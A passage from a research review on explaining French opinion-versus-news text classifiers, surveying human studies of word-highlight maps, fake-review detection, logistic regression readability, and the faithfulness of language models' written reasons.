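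The readers, too, took context into account. About twelve students read each excerpt, and on average they highlighted an occurrence of *on* by itself 1.72 times, or in roughly one reading in seven. They marked it more consistently when it drew the reader in or was repeated for effect than when it just meant "people", as in a report about marine mammals on the Belgian coast. The linguistic map, by contrast, gives every *on* in a text the same weight. Readers agreed much more on more specific words such as *hypocrisie* ("hypocrisy"), which they marked in about two thirds of readings.

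Other highlighted words have no feature of their own in the regression. Students often marked words that organise an argument, such as *donc* ("therefore") and *bref* ("in short"). They also often marked the verb forms *doit* and *doivent* ("must"), which received 28 highlights for 19 occurrences. The regression counts "must" only as a verb, and verbs count towards news. Readers found one opinion excerpt full of such obligations quite subjective, although it came from an article with a low score. Bogaert's later version of the regression does count discourse markers, so its maps might come closer to the highlights, but nobody has measured this either.

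### A good match with a poor explanation

A map can match the readers' highlights perfectly and still be unfaithful to the model. In the excerpt that split the models, readers highlighted reasons for calling it opinion, but 57 models called it news. For those models, a map full of the highlighted words would have looked sensible but explained a decision they did not make. Their actual maps, which mark the quoted sentence and its source, agree poorly with the readers' highlights but are much more useful for finding out what went wrong.

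Highlights also depend on the instructions readers get. The 36 students had to mark signs of the author's opinion, so they couldn't show what makes a report look like news. The 42 readers in the later study could mark the reasons for either label, and in news reports they chose dates, figures and sources. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that their highlighting tool and its three grades may have influenced the answers. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually treat human highlights as the truth when they evaluate explanations, although the annotation process often biases the highlights. They examine whether webcam recordings of people's eye movements could replace highlights. Such recordings don't require people to explain themselves, but a reader may look at a word for a long time because it is rare or hard to understand.

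Highlights are therefore better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness, but even their evidence about plausibility is indirect. They show which words people would choose themselves, but people may also find a map convincing when it differs from their own choice. Bogaert calls for a more direct experiment, which would show readers maps from equally accurate models and test whether the choice of map changes how they label the text.

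## Experiments in which people use the explanations

Bogaert calls for experiments that give people a task and test whether word maps help them do it better. In some experiments people try to label a text correctly, and in others they try to predict the model's label, which measures simulatability. These tasks have different correct answers when the model is wrong. A reader who knows that a classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review can predict some of its mistakes and avoid repeating them.

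The two experiments that come closest to comparing a simple model with a transformer both use fake hotel reviews. A public collection contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fakes by paid writers who imagined their stay. People tell the two apart correctly only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even simple classifiers are right more than 85% of the time, so readers can learn something from the model.

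### Highlights from a simple model and from a transformer

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested whether highlights help people spot fake reviews. Their simple model, a linear support vector machine (SVM) on word counts, labelled 86.3% of the test reviews correctly, and their transformer, BERT, labelled 90.9% correctly. They recruited 480 people online, divided them at random into six groups of 80 and asked each person to label 20 reviews. In every review, the researchers highlighted the ten words most important to the model's prediction, without revealing the prediction itself.

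The highlights came from the SVM's coefficients, from BERT's attention scores or from LIME applied to BERT. For each source, one group went straight to the task and another first practised on ten reviews with the same kind of highlights. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Whether or not they had practised, people did best with the SVM's highlights, less well with LIME's and worst with those from BERT's attention scores. All the differences between the sources were statistically significant.

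The paper gives the size of these effects as η², the share of the variation in people's accuracy that a factor accounts for, which was 0.13 for the source of the highlights and 0.049 for the practice. With only 20 reviews per person, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the accuracy gap between the SVM's highlights and BERT's attention scores was therefore at least nine points, and the practice raised accuracy by at least five. The margin of error on a comparison between two sources is two or three points.

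Lai and colleagues conclude that explanations from simple models are more useful to people, but some of the gap may come from the colours of the highlights. The SVM and LIME highlights were red for words that suggested a fake review and green for words that suggested a genuine one. Attention scores are never negative, so the attention highlights had only one colour. In a separate experiment with another 480 people, accuracy with the SVM's own highlights in one colour was not significantly better than with no highlights. With two colours, it rose from about 60% to about 70%. The French word maps also have only one colour, so they would probably help a reader little if they did not know the predicted label.

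The comparison between the SVM and LIME doesn't have this problem, but it changes the type of explanation along with the model. The SVM's coefficients are a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole. "Chicago" has the same weight in every review, so a reader can learn it as a rule. LIME gives a local explanation, which describes one decision. It calculates new weights for each review, so a word may be dark red in one and pale in the next. People may have found either BERT or LIME harder to learn from. LIME highlights for the SVM would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the experiment did not include them.

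Even with the best explanations, people were only about 70% accurate, when they could have scored 86% by accepting all of the SVM's labels. In the experiment with different colours, 26 of the 320 people who saw two-colour highlights beat the SVM on their 20 reviews, but that is roughly the number expected by chance if everyone were 70% accurate and made mistakes independently of the model. Part of the improvement may also come from copying the model's predictions, since a reader who sees eight red words and two green ones can guess what the model predicted.

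An SVM that uses word counts is also very different from Escouflaire's logistic regression on linguistic features. The closest thing to such features in these experiments is a list of rules that Lai and colleagues took from earlier research on the same reviews and used as a tutorial. According to the rules, for example, fake reviews contain more verbs and superlatives, and genuine reviews contain more spatial details.

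People who read this list before labelling reviews without highlights did significantly better than people without a tutorial. They did no better than people who had studied highlighted examples, and accuracy was around 60% after every kind of tutorial. People therefore seem to learn about as well from a few rules about linguistic features as from examples with highlighted words, at least when they have to rely on memory. The researchers did not test a map that applies such rules to each text, as the linguistic attention map does.

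### Global and local explanations of the same transformer

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared global and local explanations of a single transformer. The 173 participants first guessed whether a model would label a hotel review as genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its label. They could reword the review or change irrelevant details, but not the experience it described. After each edit, they saw the model's new confidence.

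Each participant worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with one test review after every two practice reviews. The explanations appeared only in the practice reviews, so the test measured what people had learned from them. Each of the seven groups had about 25 people. Two groups worked with a logistic regression on word counts (87.8% accurate) and five with BERT (89.8%). For each model, a control group saw no explanations.

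Two of the BERT groups saw local explanations, one from LIME and the other from integrated gradients, which tracks how the output changes as the input moves step by step from a neutral starting point to the actual text. For the global explanations, the researchers trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT's labels on 13,700 additional reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the student's coefficients. Another saw the same highlights and a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest coefficients for each label.

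The table shows how much further the model's confidence fell, in percentage points, than in the control group for the same model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Explanation | Practice (explanation visible) | Test (explanation hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Its own coefficients | 13.8 (7.6 to 19.9) | 2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT | LIME | −0.3 (−6.4 to 5.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
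| BERT | Integrated gradients | 6.7 (0.7 to 12.6) | 1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT | Student's coefficients | 11.7 (5.7 to 17.7) | 5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT | Student's coefficients and cue words | 19.1 (13.3 to 25.0) | 14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

Only the group with the list of cue words clearly did better in the test. The share of test reviews in which it changed BERT's label was also 18.7 percentage points higher than the control group's (interval 10.8 to 26.6). The paper's text describes the 2.9-point gain for the logistic regression as significant at the 5% level, but its results table marks the gain as significant only at the 10% level, and the interval includes 0. There is therefore only weak evidence that people learned anything lasting from the logistic regression's coefficients.

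The last four rows use the same BERT model, so the differences between them come from the explanations. LIME didn't help even while people could see it, although they followed it closely. They made 67% of their first word substitutions among the 20% of words that LIME marked most strongly, compared with 47% for the student's highlights. Integrated gradients helped only while people could see it. Most of the lasting benefit came from the list, which people could memorise and apply to any review.

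Comparing the group that saw the logistic regression's coefficients with the group that saw the student's shows the effect of the model, since both groups saw linear weights and neither saw a list. Their gains in the test were 2.9 points with the logistic regression and 5.0 with the student. The intervals are too wide to rank the two models, but these results don't suggest that the logistic regression was easier to learn. The SVM's lead over BERT in the experiment by Lai and colleagues may therefore come more from its global weights than from its simplicity, although participants there had to label reviews, not influence the model.

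This is an argument against the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A newsroom could keep its transformer and train a linear student to explain it, although the explanations would be somewhat less faithful. Arora and colleagues' student gave a different label from BERT on almost one review in eight. A student might also reduce the problem of random seeds. It is trained only on the transformer's labels, and equally accurate transformers give most texts the same label, so their students should have similar coefficients. That would be easy to test on the 200 copies of CamemBERT.

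### Predicting the model's label

None of the explanations helped people guess the models' labels. Average accuracy was between 53% and 61% in every group, including the controls. The largest gain over a control group was 3.4 points, for the student's highlights, with an interval from −2.0 to 8.8. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but a large one is unlikely. The result for logistic regression is more surprising than that for BERT, because many people assume anyone can follow a linear model.

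Participants always guessed before seeing the explanation, so they had to remember what they had learned from earlier reviews. Arora and colleagues chose this order because a visible explanation can give away the label. They cite a similar result from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which people saw 16 explained examples and then guessed without help. None of the five explanation methods clearly improved their guesses about text classifiers, and participants said that what they had learned was hard to retain.

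Other experiments keep the explanation visible, which is closer to how a reader would use a word map. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) highlighted the top 10 or 20 words in film reviews and in newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Crowdworkers then guessed how a small neural network had classified each text. The network had mislabelled many of the texts, so participants could not succeed just by labelling the texts themselves. For the newsgroup posts alone, 406 people made 7,200 guesses.

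Nguyen's experiment was meant to check a common automatic test, which deletes the highlighted words and measures how much the model's output changes. People's results correlated moderately with this test, and other factors also influenced their judgements. A good score on a deletion test is some evidence that an explanation will help readers, but it doesn't replace testing the explanation with them. Nguyen also trained a logistic regression on word counts but showed people only the neural network's highlights, so the experiment can't show which model's highlights are easier to use.

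The automatic part of the study did include both models. When Nguyen deleted words from film reviews in order of importance, the logistic regression changed its label after losing 4.5% of the words on average, and the neural network after 6.4%. A short list of highlights may therefore account for slightly more of a simple model's decision. But the network was not a transformer, and the task mattered more than the model, since the percentages were several times higher for the newsgroup posts.

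*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) reports a much larger benefit for a transformer. The researchers trained BERT to recognise counter speech (replies that oppose hateful messages) in YouTube comments. Participants guessed BERT's label for five comments, first from the text alone and then with highlights from LIME, from integrated gradients and from GlobEnc, which builds on attention scores. Each kind of highlight raised the share of correct guesses by at least 12.9%.

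This figure is less impressive than it looks because BERT had labelled all five comments correctly, so anyone who recognised counter speech would also have predicted BERT's label. Participants saw the same comments four times, always starting with the version without highlights, so part of the improvement may come from having more time to think about them. The study also used only five texts, and the paper does not state how many people took part.

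In the same study, participants' impressions did not match their performance, which is a reason not to rely on impressions when choosing a method. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.6 without highlights, 3.5 with GlobEnc, 3.0 with LIME and 2.7 with integrated gradients. Yet they guessed correctly most often with integrated gradients. In a second task, people rated LIME highest on average for helpfulness and trustworthiness.

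### How readers misread highlights

Readers can also misunderstand a word map before they draw any conclusion from it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews with words in different shades of red. For one word in each review, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The shades were random, and a reader who understood the map perfectly would have rated words by shade alone.

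The shade had by far the strongest influence on the 7,500 ratings. Words of about eight letters received higher ratings than shorter words of the same shade, probably because their coloured area was larger. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also seemed more important to people. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually as people worked through the 150 reviews.

The researchers repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English speakers and weights from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Apart from the shade, word length was the only factor that influenced ratings in all three experiments. In the German experiment, capital letters and a word's grammatical role also influenced them.

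These errors would affect the maps of both CamemBERT and the logistic regression. Both models often give weight to punctuation marks, which are only a character long and which few readers expect to matter. One of Schuff and colleagues' participants rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why it would be important. Readers may therefore underrate the exclamation marks in the linguistic attention map, even though they are strong evidence for opinion in Escouflaire's model.

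Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. Readers might therefore overlook many of the small weights in CamemBERT's map, but they would miss little in the linguistic map.

Neighbouring words also distort how people read these explanations. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the importance of words in 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They shaded the words at random for 64 participants and by SHAP weight for another 36. With random shading, a dark word on the left tended to make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and less important if they did not.

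With SHAP weights, the word on the right had this kind of effect within phrases, perhaps because the SHAP weights of neighbouring words are related. The direction of the influence is therefore uncertain, but both versions show that people don't read each weight separately. The (1,1,1) assumption holds that readers can understand only single words with one weight each, but readers seem to group words into phrases even when the map shows them separately. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should stay at the level of words.

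Some of the distortion is avoidable. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with small bar charts, word length no longer influenced the ratings. Adjusting the colours according to how strongly people were likely to overrate or underrate each word reduced the upward drift. These changes would improve the maps of any classifier and may require fewer resources than training dozens of transformers to reduce the noise.

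### How readable is a logistic regression?

The case for logistic regression depends on people being able to understand the model from its coefficients. However, its outputs are probabilities, while its coefficients describe log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25%. Both want to know how their risk would change if a feature with a coefficient of 1.61 increased by one unit.

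A coefficient of 1.61 multiplies the odds by about 5. Alice's odds rise from 0.11 to 0.56, which takes her probability from 10% to 36%. Bob's odds rise from 0.33 to 1.67, which takes his probability from 25% to 62.5%. The same change in the feature adds 26 percentage points to Alice's risk and 37.5 to Bob's, and only Bob ends up above 50%. Neither could have seen this from the coefficient without doing the calculation.

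The researchers then tested AI specialists at their own firm, the bank JP Morgan. They analysed the answers of 36 people, who saw the coefficients of small models with only two features, along with an input and its output. Participants had to predict whether the output would rise or fall after a change in one feature, and by roughly how much. Each logistic regression came with a linearised version that replaces the curve between log-odds and probability with a straight line:

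p ≈ 1/2 + (b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂) / 5.2

where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. With this version, a coefficient divided by 5.2 is simply the change in probability, about 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob.

Participants correctly predicted the direction of the change slightly more often with the linearised model than with the logistic regression. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points. For the size of the change, the interval was 23 to 50 points, and the most common answer for the logistic regression was "don't know". Only one person found the logistic regression the easiest to use, while most preferred neither model.

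The experiment shows that coefficients alone, even with a few examples, are not enough to make a model's behaviour obvious to experts. It doesn't show that the specialists misunderstood logistic regression, because nobody told them which kind of model they were looking at. Some could have done the calculation if they had known. The direction of an effect is much easier to read, and direction is most of what a word map needs to show.

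The linearised version would be an easy improvement for the French model. In Escouflaire's regression, one more *on* per hundred words adds about 1 to the log-odds. The linearised version turns this into just under 20 percentage points, whereas the true change is about 23 points for an article at 50% and 7 points for one at 88%. It never moves an article across 50%, so all the labels stay the same, but it rounds every probability below about 7% to 0% and every one above about 93% to 100%, which removes the differences between articles at each extreme.

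A linear model can also have too many features for people to predict its output. Arora and colleagues mention an experiment on property prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight. Escouflaire's model has eighteen, so readers probably couldn't work out its predictions in their heads.

People can also understand what a coefficient means without seeing why the model learned it. In product reviews, a logistic regression may learn that the word "problems" signals a positive review and "fit" a negative one. Both associations are real, because satisfied customers write "no problems" and people mostly mention the fit of a product when it doesn't fit. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied how well people cope with such words. They trained logistic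 regressions on Amazon reviews and picked words that had large coefficients but seemed neutral or suggested the opposite label.

Each of 300 participants judged four of these words. Without help, they chose the right sentiment 50% of the time. They both chose the right sentiment and agreed that a model should count the word as strong evidence only 25% of the time. Guessing would give the same figures. The researchers had selected puzzling words, so people would do much better on "great" or "terrible", but they hardly need an explanation for words like those.

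A pie chart showing the word's share of positive and negative reviews helped people choose the right answer, but they did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Example reviews or common phrases containing the word made them better at describing how customers use it. People did best when they had the chart and either the examples or the phrases, though nothing made them significantly more confident.

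The same problem appeared in the experiments with fake reviews. Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students, and all 12 who had seen highlighted examples were confused about why the words mattered. For example, "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review because someone inventing a stay tends to name the city instead of specific places. Some linguistic features, such as first-person pronouns counting towards news, can be just as puzzling, but a linguist has far fewer of them to explain.

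### Language models in place of readers

Recent research on predicting a model's output has moved away from comparing simple models with transformers, and some of it no longer uses human participants. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) still had people predict the output, but its explanations named broader concepts. Without an explanation, participants correctly predicted 81% of the labels for beer reviews and 71% for news topics, the tasks they found hardest. When people can classify the texts themselves, an explanation can improve their predictions only a little.

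Language models used in place of human readers have the same advantage to a greater degree. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to predict the labels that text classifiers had assigned. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names. To do so, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are difficult for both.

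Adding LIME's word weights for example texts changed the predictions of three of the four language models only a little, and the usual pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Explanations based on concepts and written reasons also had small effects. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, that the models could not simply solve themselves. Small differences in such scores are therefore poor evidence that one word map would help people more than another.

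Hiding the names of the classes forces the language models to use the explanations, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing what a label such as "Class 1" stands for. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that gave only the name of the predicted class. It scored higher than every real concept-based method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

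*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* instead trains a second model to imitate the classifier. The score is the imitator's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. The imitator also receives explanations for the new texts whose labels it has to predict, so here too a high score may come from an explanation that reveals the label.

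## Phrases, written reasons and other explanations richer than word weights

Bogaert and Standaert limit their conclusion about the transformer to maps with one weight per word, averaged over many models. They suggest that a transformer might do better if explanations could also show combinations of words, several weights per word or the spread of weights across models. Each of these would abandon the (1,1,1) assumption about what readers can understand.

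Single-word weights can hide how words combine, as in "not bad". Suppose a classifier gives film reviews a positive score for praise. A review containing "not bad" scores 1, but it scores −2 if "not" is removed, −0.5 if "bad" is removed and 0 if both are removed. SHAP averages how much a word changes the score when it is added first and when it is added second. "Not" adds −0.5 when added first and 3 when added second, so its weight is 1.25, while the weight of "bad" is −0.25. The weights correctly add up to 1, but they make "not" look like praise and "bad" look almost irrelevant. An explanation with word pairs would show each word's own score and an interaction of 3.5, the amount by which the pair's score exceeds the sum of the two words' own scores.

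Word pairs could also give more stable explanations, if some of the disagreement between transformers comes from dividing a phrase's weight differently among its words. Bogaert and Standaert expect word combinations to make explanations more faithful too, since some of the transformers' accuracy probably comes from these combinations. But a 50-word text has 1,225 pairs and a 400-word text has 79,800, which is too many to read, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

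Giving each word several weights would help readers see why it matters. The linguistic attention map could show a word's share as an adjective separately from its share as a sentiment word, and readers would need only a legend to understand it. For a transformer, the separate weights might come from its attention heads, but CamemBERT has 144 unnamed heads, so a legend would explain little.

A map could put hatching on words whose weight varies a lot between models. Readers would have to understand that the hatching describes a hundred models, not just the one that labelled their article. Alternatively, the map could shade only the words that get a high weight in, say, 90 of the 100 models. This would be as easy to read as an ordinary map, but it might be almost empty if the models agree as weakly as the French transformers.

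Bogaert tested none of these formats in his thesis. Other researchers have tested phrases and sentences, though not on the French news task.

### Highlighting phrases and sentences

A tree can show how words combine. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build one by splitting a text into smaller and smaller groups of words and giving each group a weight. For "not bad", a reader would see a positive phrase at one level and the negative word "bad" at the next. They tried the method on BERT and two older kinds of neural network, using automatic tests and human evaluators, and concluded that the trees were faithful to the models and that people could interpret them.

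Other explanations link phrases that are far apart. This is most useful when a model has to compare two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. An example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* connects "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other. The thesis compared single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, and phrase pairs did best on most measures. However, there was a trade-off between agreement with the phrases people had marked and comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted text is removed.

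*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) found a similar weakness. Its phrase pairs were often enough on their own to preserve the model's prediction, but the model often still had other evidence for that prediction when they were removed. Simple baselines, including one made of random phrases, did much better on the removal test. Telling opinion from news involves only one text, so links between phrases may be less useful there.

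Whole sentences are easier to show and may make explanations more stable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They listed the quarter of words, and separately the quarter of sentences, with the highest SHAP weights in each model. They then measured the overlap between the two models' lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number on either. On film reviews, the overlap was 5 to 22 percentage points higher for sentences than for words, depending on the type of transformer, and on medical abstracts it was 9 to 17 points higher. On Wikipedia articles, which the models classified as promotional or neutral, it was 4 to 25 points lower.

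With BERT, the lists of top sentences were identical for 53% of the film reviews, while the lists of top words were never identical. Sentence lists are more likely to match by chance because a text has fewer sentences than words. In a four-sentence text, the top quarter is a single sentence, and two random maps would share the same top sentence a quarter of the time. The observed 53% is well above that rate, and chance agreement is rarer in longer texts.

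Zafar and colleagues point out that adding up the weights in each sentence works only for methods whose weights sum to the output score. The version of LRP used for CamemBERT doesn't have this property, so it doesn't support repeating the test on the French models this way.

Zafar and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label film reviews and Wikipedia articles, with about a tenth of each text highlighted or with no highlights. These are the shares they labelled correctly:

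| Texts | No highlights | Highlighted words | Highlighted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles | 62% | 61% | 65% |

The paper concludes that highlighting sentences is significantly more effective than highlighting words, but neither difference in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the film reviews, people did best with no highlights. On the Wikipedia articles, people who saw highlighted words took about 50% longer than those who saw highlighted sentences, though times varied widely within each group.

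### Letting users group the words

An automatic method needs a rule for where a phrase begins and ends. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with large units such as paragraphs and divides only the most important ones further. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users select words on the screen and group them. The tool then removes many combinations of groups, collects ten answers from a language model for each shortened text, and calculates a SHAP weight for each group.

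In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer doesn't eat raw meat. Weights for whole sentences identified the relevant passages, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore separated phrases such as "signature and only dish". The fidelity score, which measures how quickly the model's answer changes as the tool removes or restores the most important groups, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

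Ten people then used CafGa to explain a language model's answers on five kinds of task. Four other people, all of whom work with AI, compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and one by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Averaged over the tasks, they chose the human groupings as most helpful 64% of the time, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%.

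These percentages are rough because they come from four judges and ten sets of explanations. They also measure only which explanation the judges found most informative about the model's logic. Nobody tested whether the judges could then predict the model's answers.

Users have to do much more work with CafGa than with a finished map. The four novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, while the six people with machine-learning experience rated it at 5.0. Both groups still found it helpful for understanding the model. CafGa may also replace one kind of variation with another, because two users who group the words differently will get different explanations of the same answer.

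### Written reasons and their ratings

A generative model can spare readers this work by explaining a label in ordinary prose. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), people strongly preferred such explanations to highlighted words. The researchers first asked ten people what makes a product review look fake. They wrote the cues people mentioned, such as contradictions, excessive detail and pushy recommendations, into a prompt for ChatGPT, which labelled each review and used the cues to explain its label. A second prompt told it to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for online shoppers. The highlighted words came from applying LRP to a different classifier.

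For each of six reviews, 166 people compared highlighting and written reasons side by side on six qualities, using a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written reasons much better). The averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for mental effort, where a positive score means the written reasons took less effort.

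Participants seem to have expressed one overall preference, so these are not six separate findings. The estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was 0.99, and the other qualities, except mental effort, were nearly as hard to tell apart. The analysis also treated 996 sets of ratings from 166 people as independent, which overstates the certainty. But even if each person had given the same ratings six times, the smallest of the six effects would still be more than eight standard errors from zero.

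The study doesn't show that the written reasons described the classifier better. The researchers wanted the reasons to match how people judge reviews, and they state that the prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. In one case, ChatGPT called it a contradiction that the reviewer had bought a toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. The reason sounds convincing, but a parent could easily buy the same toy twice. ChatGPT had labelled all the reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive reason for a wrong label.

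The comparison also put the highlights at a disadvantage. In the published example, the highlighted review is hard to read because it has no capitals or punctuation. Naveed and colleagues add that fake and genuine reviews often use the same vocabulary, so they don't claim that written reasons are better for every task. Several participants asked for a short written explanation together with a few highlights.

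*Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 AI experts rated a system that explains its labels in words as less useful and trustworthy after they had evaluated such explanations. The experts first rated, from 1 to 5, how useful and trustworthy they would find this system compared with one that gave only labels. They then had an hour to work through up to 70 texts from collections of hateful and neutral messages. For each text, they judged whether a reference explanation was correct and, if it was, rated three explanations by language models against it. When they answered the original questions again, their ratings had fallen on average by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness. These are very large drops, since the largest possible, from 5 to 1, is 80%.

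The explanations came from FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca, mT0 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all far weaker than the ChatGPT model in the fake-review study. The experts most often complained of logical errors and vagueness. They also rejected 38.55% of the reference explanations, so the material was part of the problem. The drop shows that these explanations disappointed the experts, but no group saw highlighted words, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred another format.

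Eleven of the same 15 experts wanted an explanation to be coherent with human reasoning, and only three wanted it to be coherent with the model's reasoning. If specialists put plausibility first, shoppers' preferences are unlikely to reveal much about faithfulness.

### Checking reasons against a logistic regression

Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, used a logistic regression to check what written reasons leave out. DeepSeek-R1 labelled texts from four public collections and explained each label. Patil trained the regression on the same collections, with words and two-word phrases as features. For each text, Patil took the five features that most influenced the regression's prediction and separated those that supported the label from those that opposed it. The table shows what percentage of these features appeared word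 for word in DeepSeek-R1's reasons.

| Texts | Supporting features, correct labels | Supporting features, wrong labels | Opposing features, correct labels | Opposing features, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries | 52.0 | 30.2 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
| News topics | 53.3 | 47.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 |
| Film reviews | 36.8 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Emotions | 41.8 | 35.0 | 37.4 | 35.3 |

Even when the label was correct, the reasons mentioned at most about half of the supporting features. Allowing small differences in spelling raised the highest figure to 61.3%. Patil reports that reasons for correct labels consistently mention more supporting features, and that reasons for wrong labels mention more opposing ones. The claim about opposing features doesn't hold for emotions, where they were slightly more common with correct labels.

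The pattern could also arise even if the reasons were not faithful. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labels a business story as technology, while the regression labels it correctly. Any defence of the technology label will mention technological terms, which count against "business" in the regression. The reasons therefore fit their labels, but this doesn't show that the words in them led to the labels.

Low coverage is equally hard to interpret. The regression's features are the words that one simple model found useful, and DeepSeek-R1 may have relied on something else, so a reason that mentions none of those words could still be faithful. Patil's regression is also quite different from Escouflaire's, because it uses individual words and phrases instead of features chosen by a linguist.

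### Tests of faithfulness

Since nobody can look up a language model's true reasons, researchers have to test its behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) works within this limit when training models to explain themselves better. Because fully faithful examples were not available, its training examples only had to score higher on behavioural tests than the models' original explanations.

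One common test of whether a written reason is faithful inserts a word into the text. If the label changes, the reason should mention that word. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a test that changes the reason instead. The model first labels the text with its own reason in view, then edits the reason as little as possible so that it supports another label. In a new session, the model labels the same text with the edited reason. If the label changes as intended, the original reason counts as faithful. But this mainly shows that the model follows a reason it is given. It might have chosen its original label in some other way and written the reason afterwards.

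A model can also explain its label by editing the text so that the label would change, for instance by turning "dull" into "gripping" in a film review. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten models on this task. The explanation is faithful if the model then gives the edited text a different label. The study also measures how small the edit is and whether it affects the words that people had marked as evidence. The faithfulness test checks a specific claim about the model's behaviour, much as a simulatability experiment would, but it covers only the one edit that the model proposes.

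The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes training models to score better on one measure of how faithful their step-by-step reasoning is, then testing them on other measures. Gains on one measure did not consistently carry over to the rest, so the measures seem to capture different properties. The thesis also reports the objection that many tests of written reasons only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Recent evidence therefore covers particular kinds of faithfulness, but no single score would settle whether a written reason is more faithful than a word map.

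### Variation between runs

Written reasons can also vary more than word maps. Even a single generative model normally generates words partly at random, so unlike LRP it may explain the same text differently each time. Bogaert concludes that such reasoning cannot guarantee faithfulness, but he didn't measure how much it varies. Randomness alone doesn't make a reason unfaithful, since two differently worded answers may mention the same evidence. Developers can largely remove the variation by making the model always output the most likely next word, but this doesn't make the reason more accurate.

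Variation between models is harder to judge. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that language models may give different but equally valid explanations for the same question. Measuring this variation would require comparing the evidence in the explanations instead of their wording, for example by checking whether each one mentions the quotations in a news report.

Word weights can also guide the written reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two systems that use highlights as cues for a language model. One produced more faithful reasons on the inserted-word test. The other uses linked phrases to explain why a model is uncertain about a claim by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. Human evaluators generally found the resulting explanations less repetitive and more helpful. But for the French transformers, the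 cues would depend on the seed, and readers could not tell this from the fluent prose.

### The missing comparison

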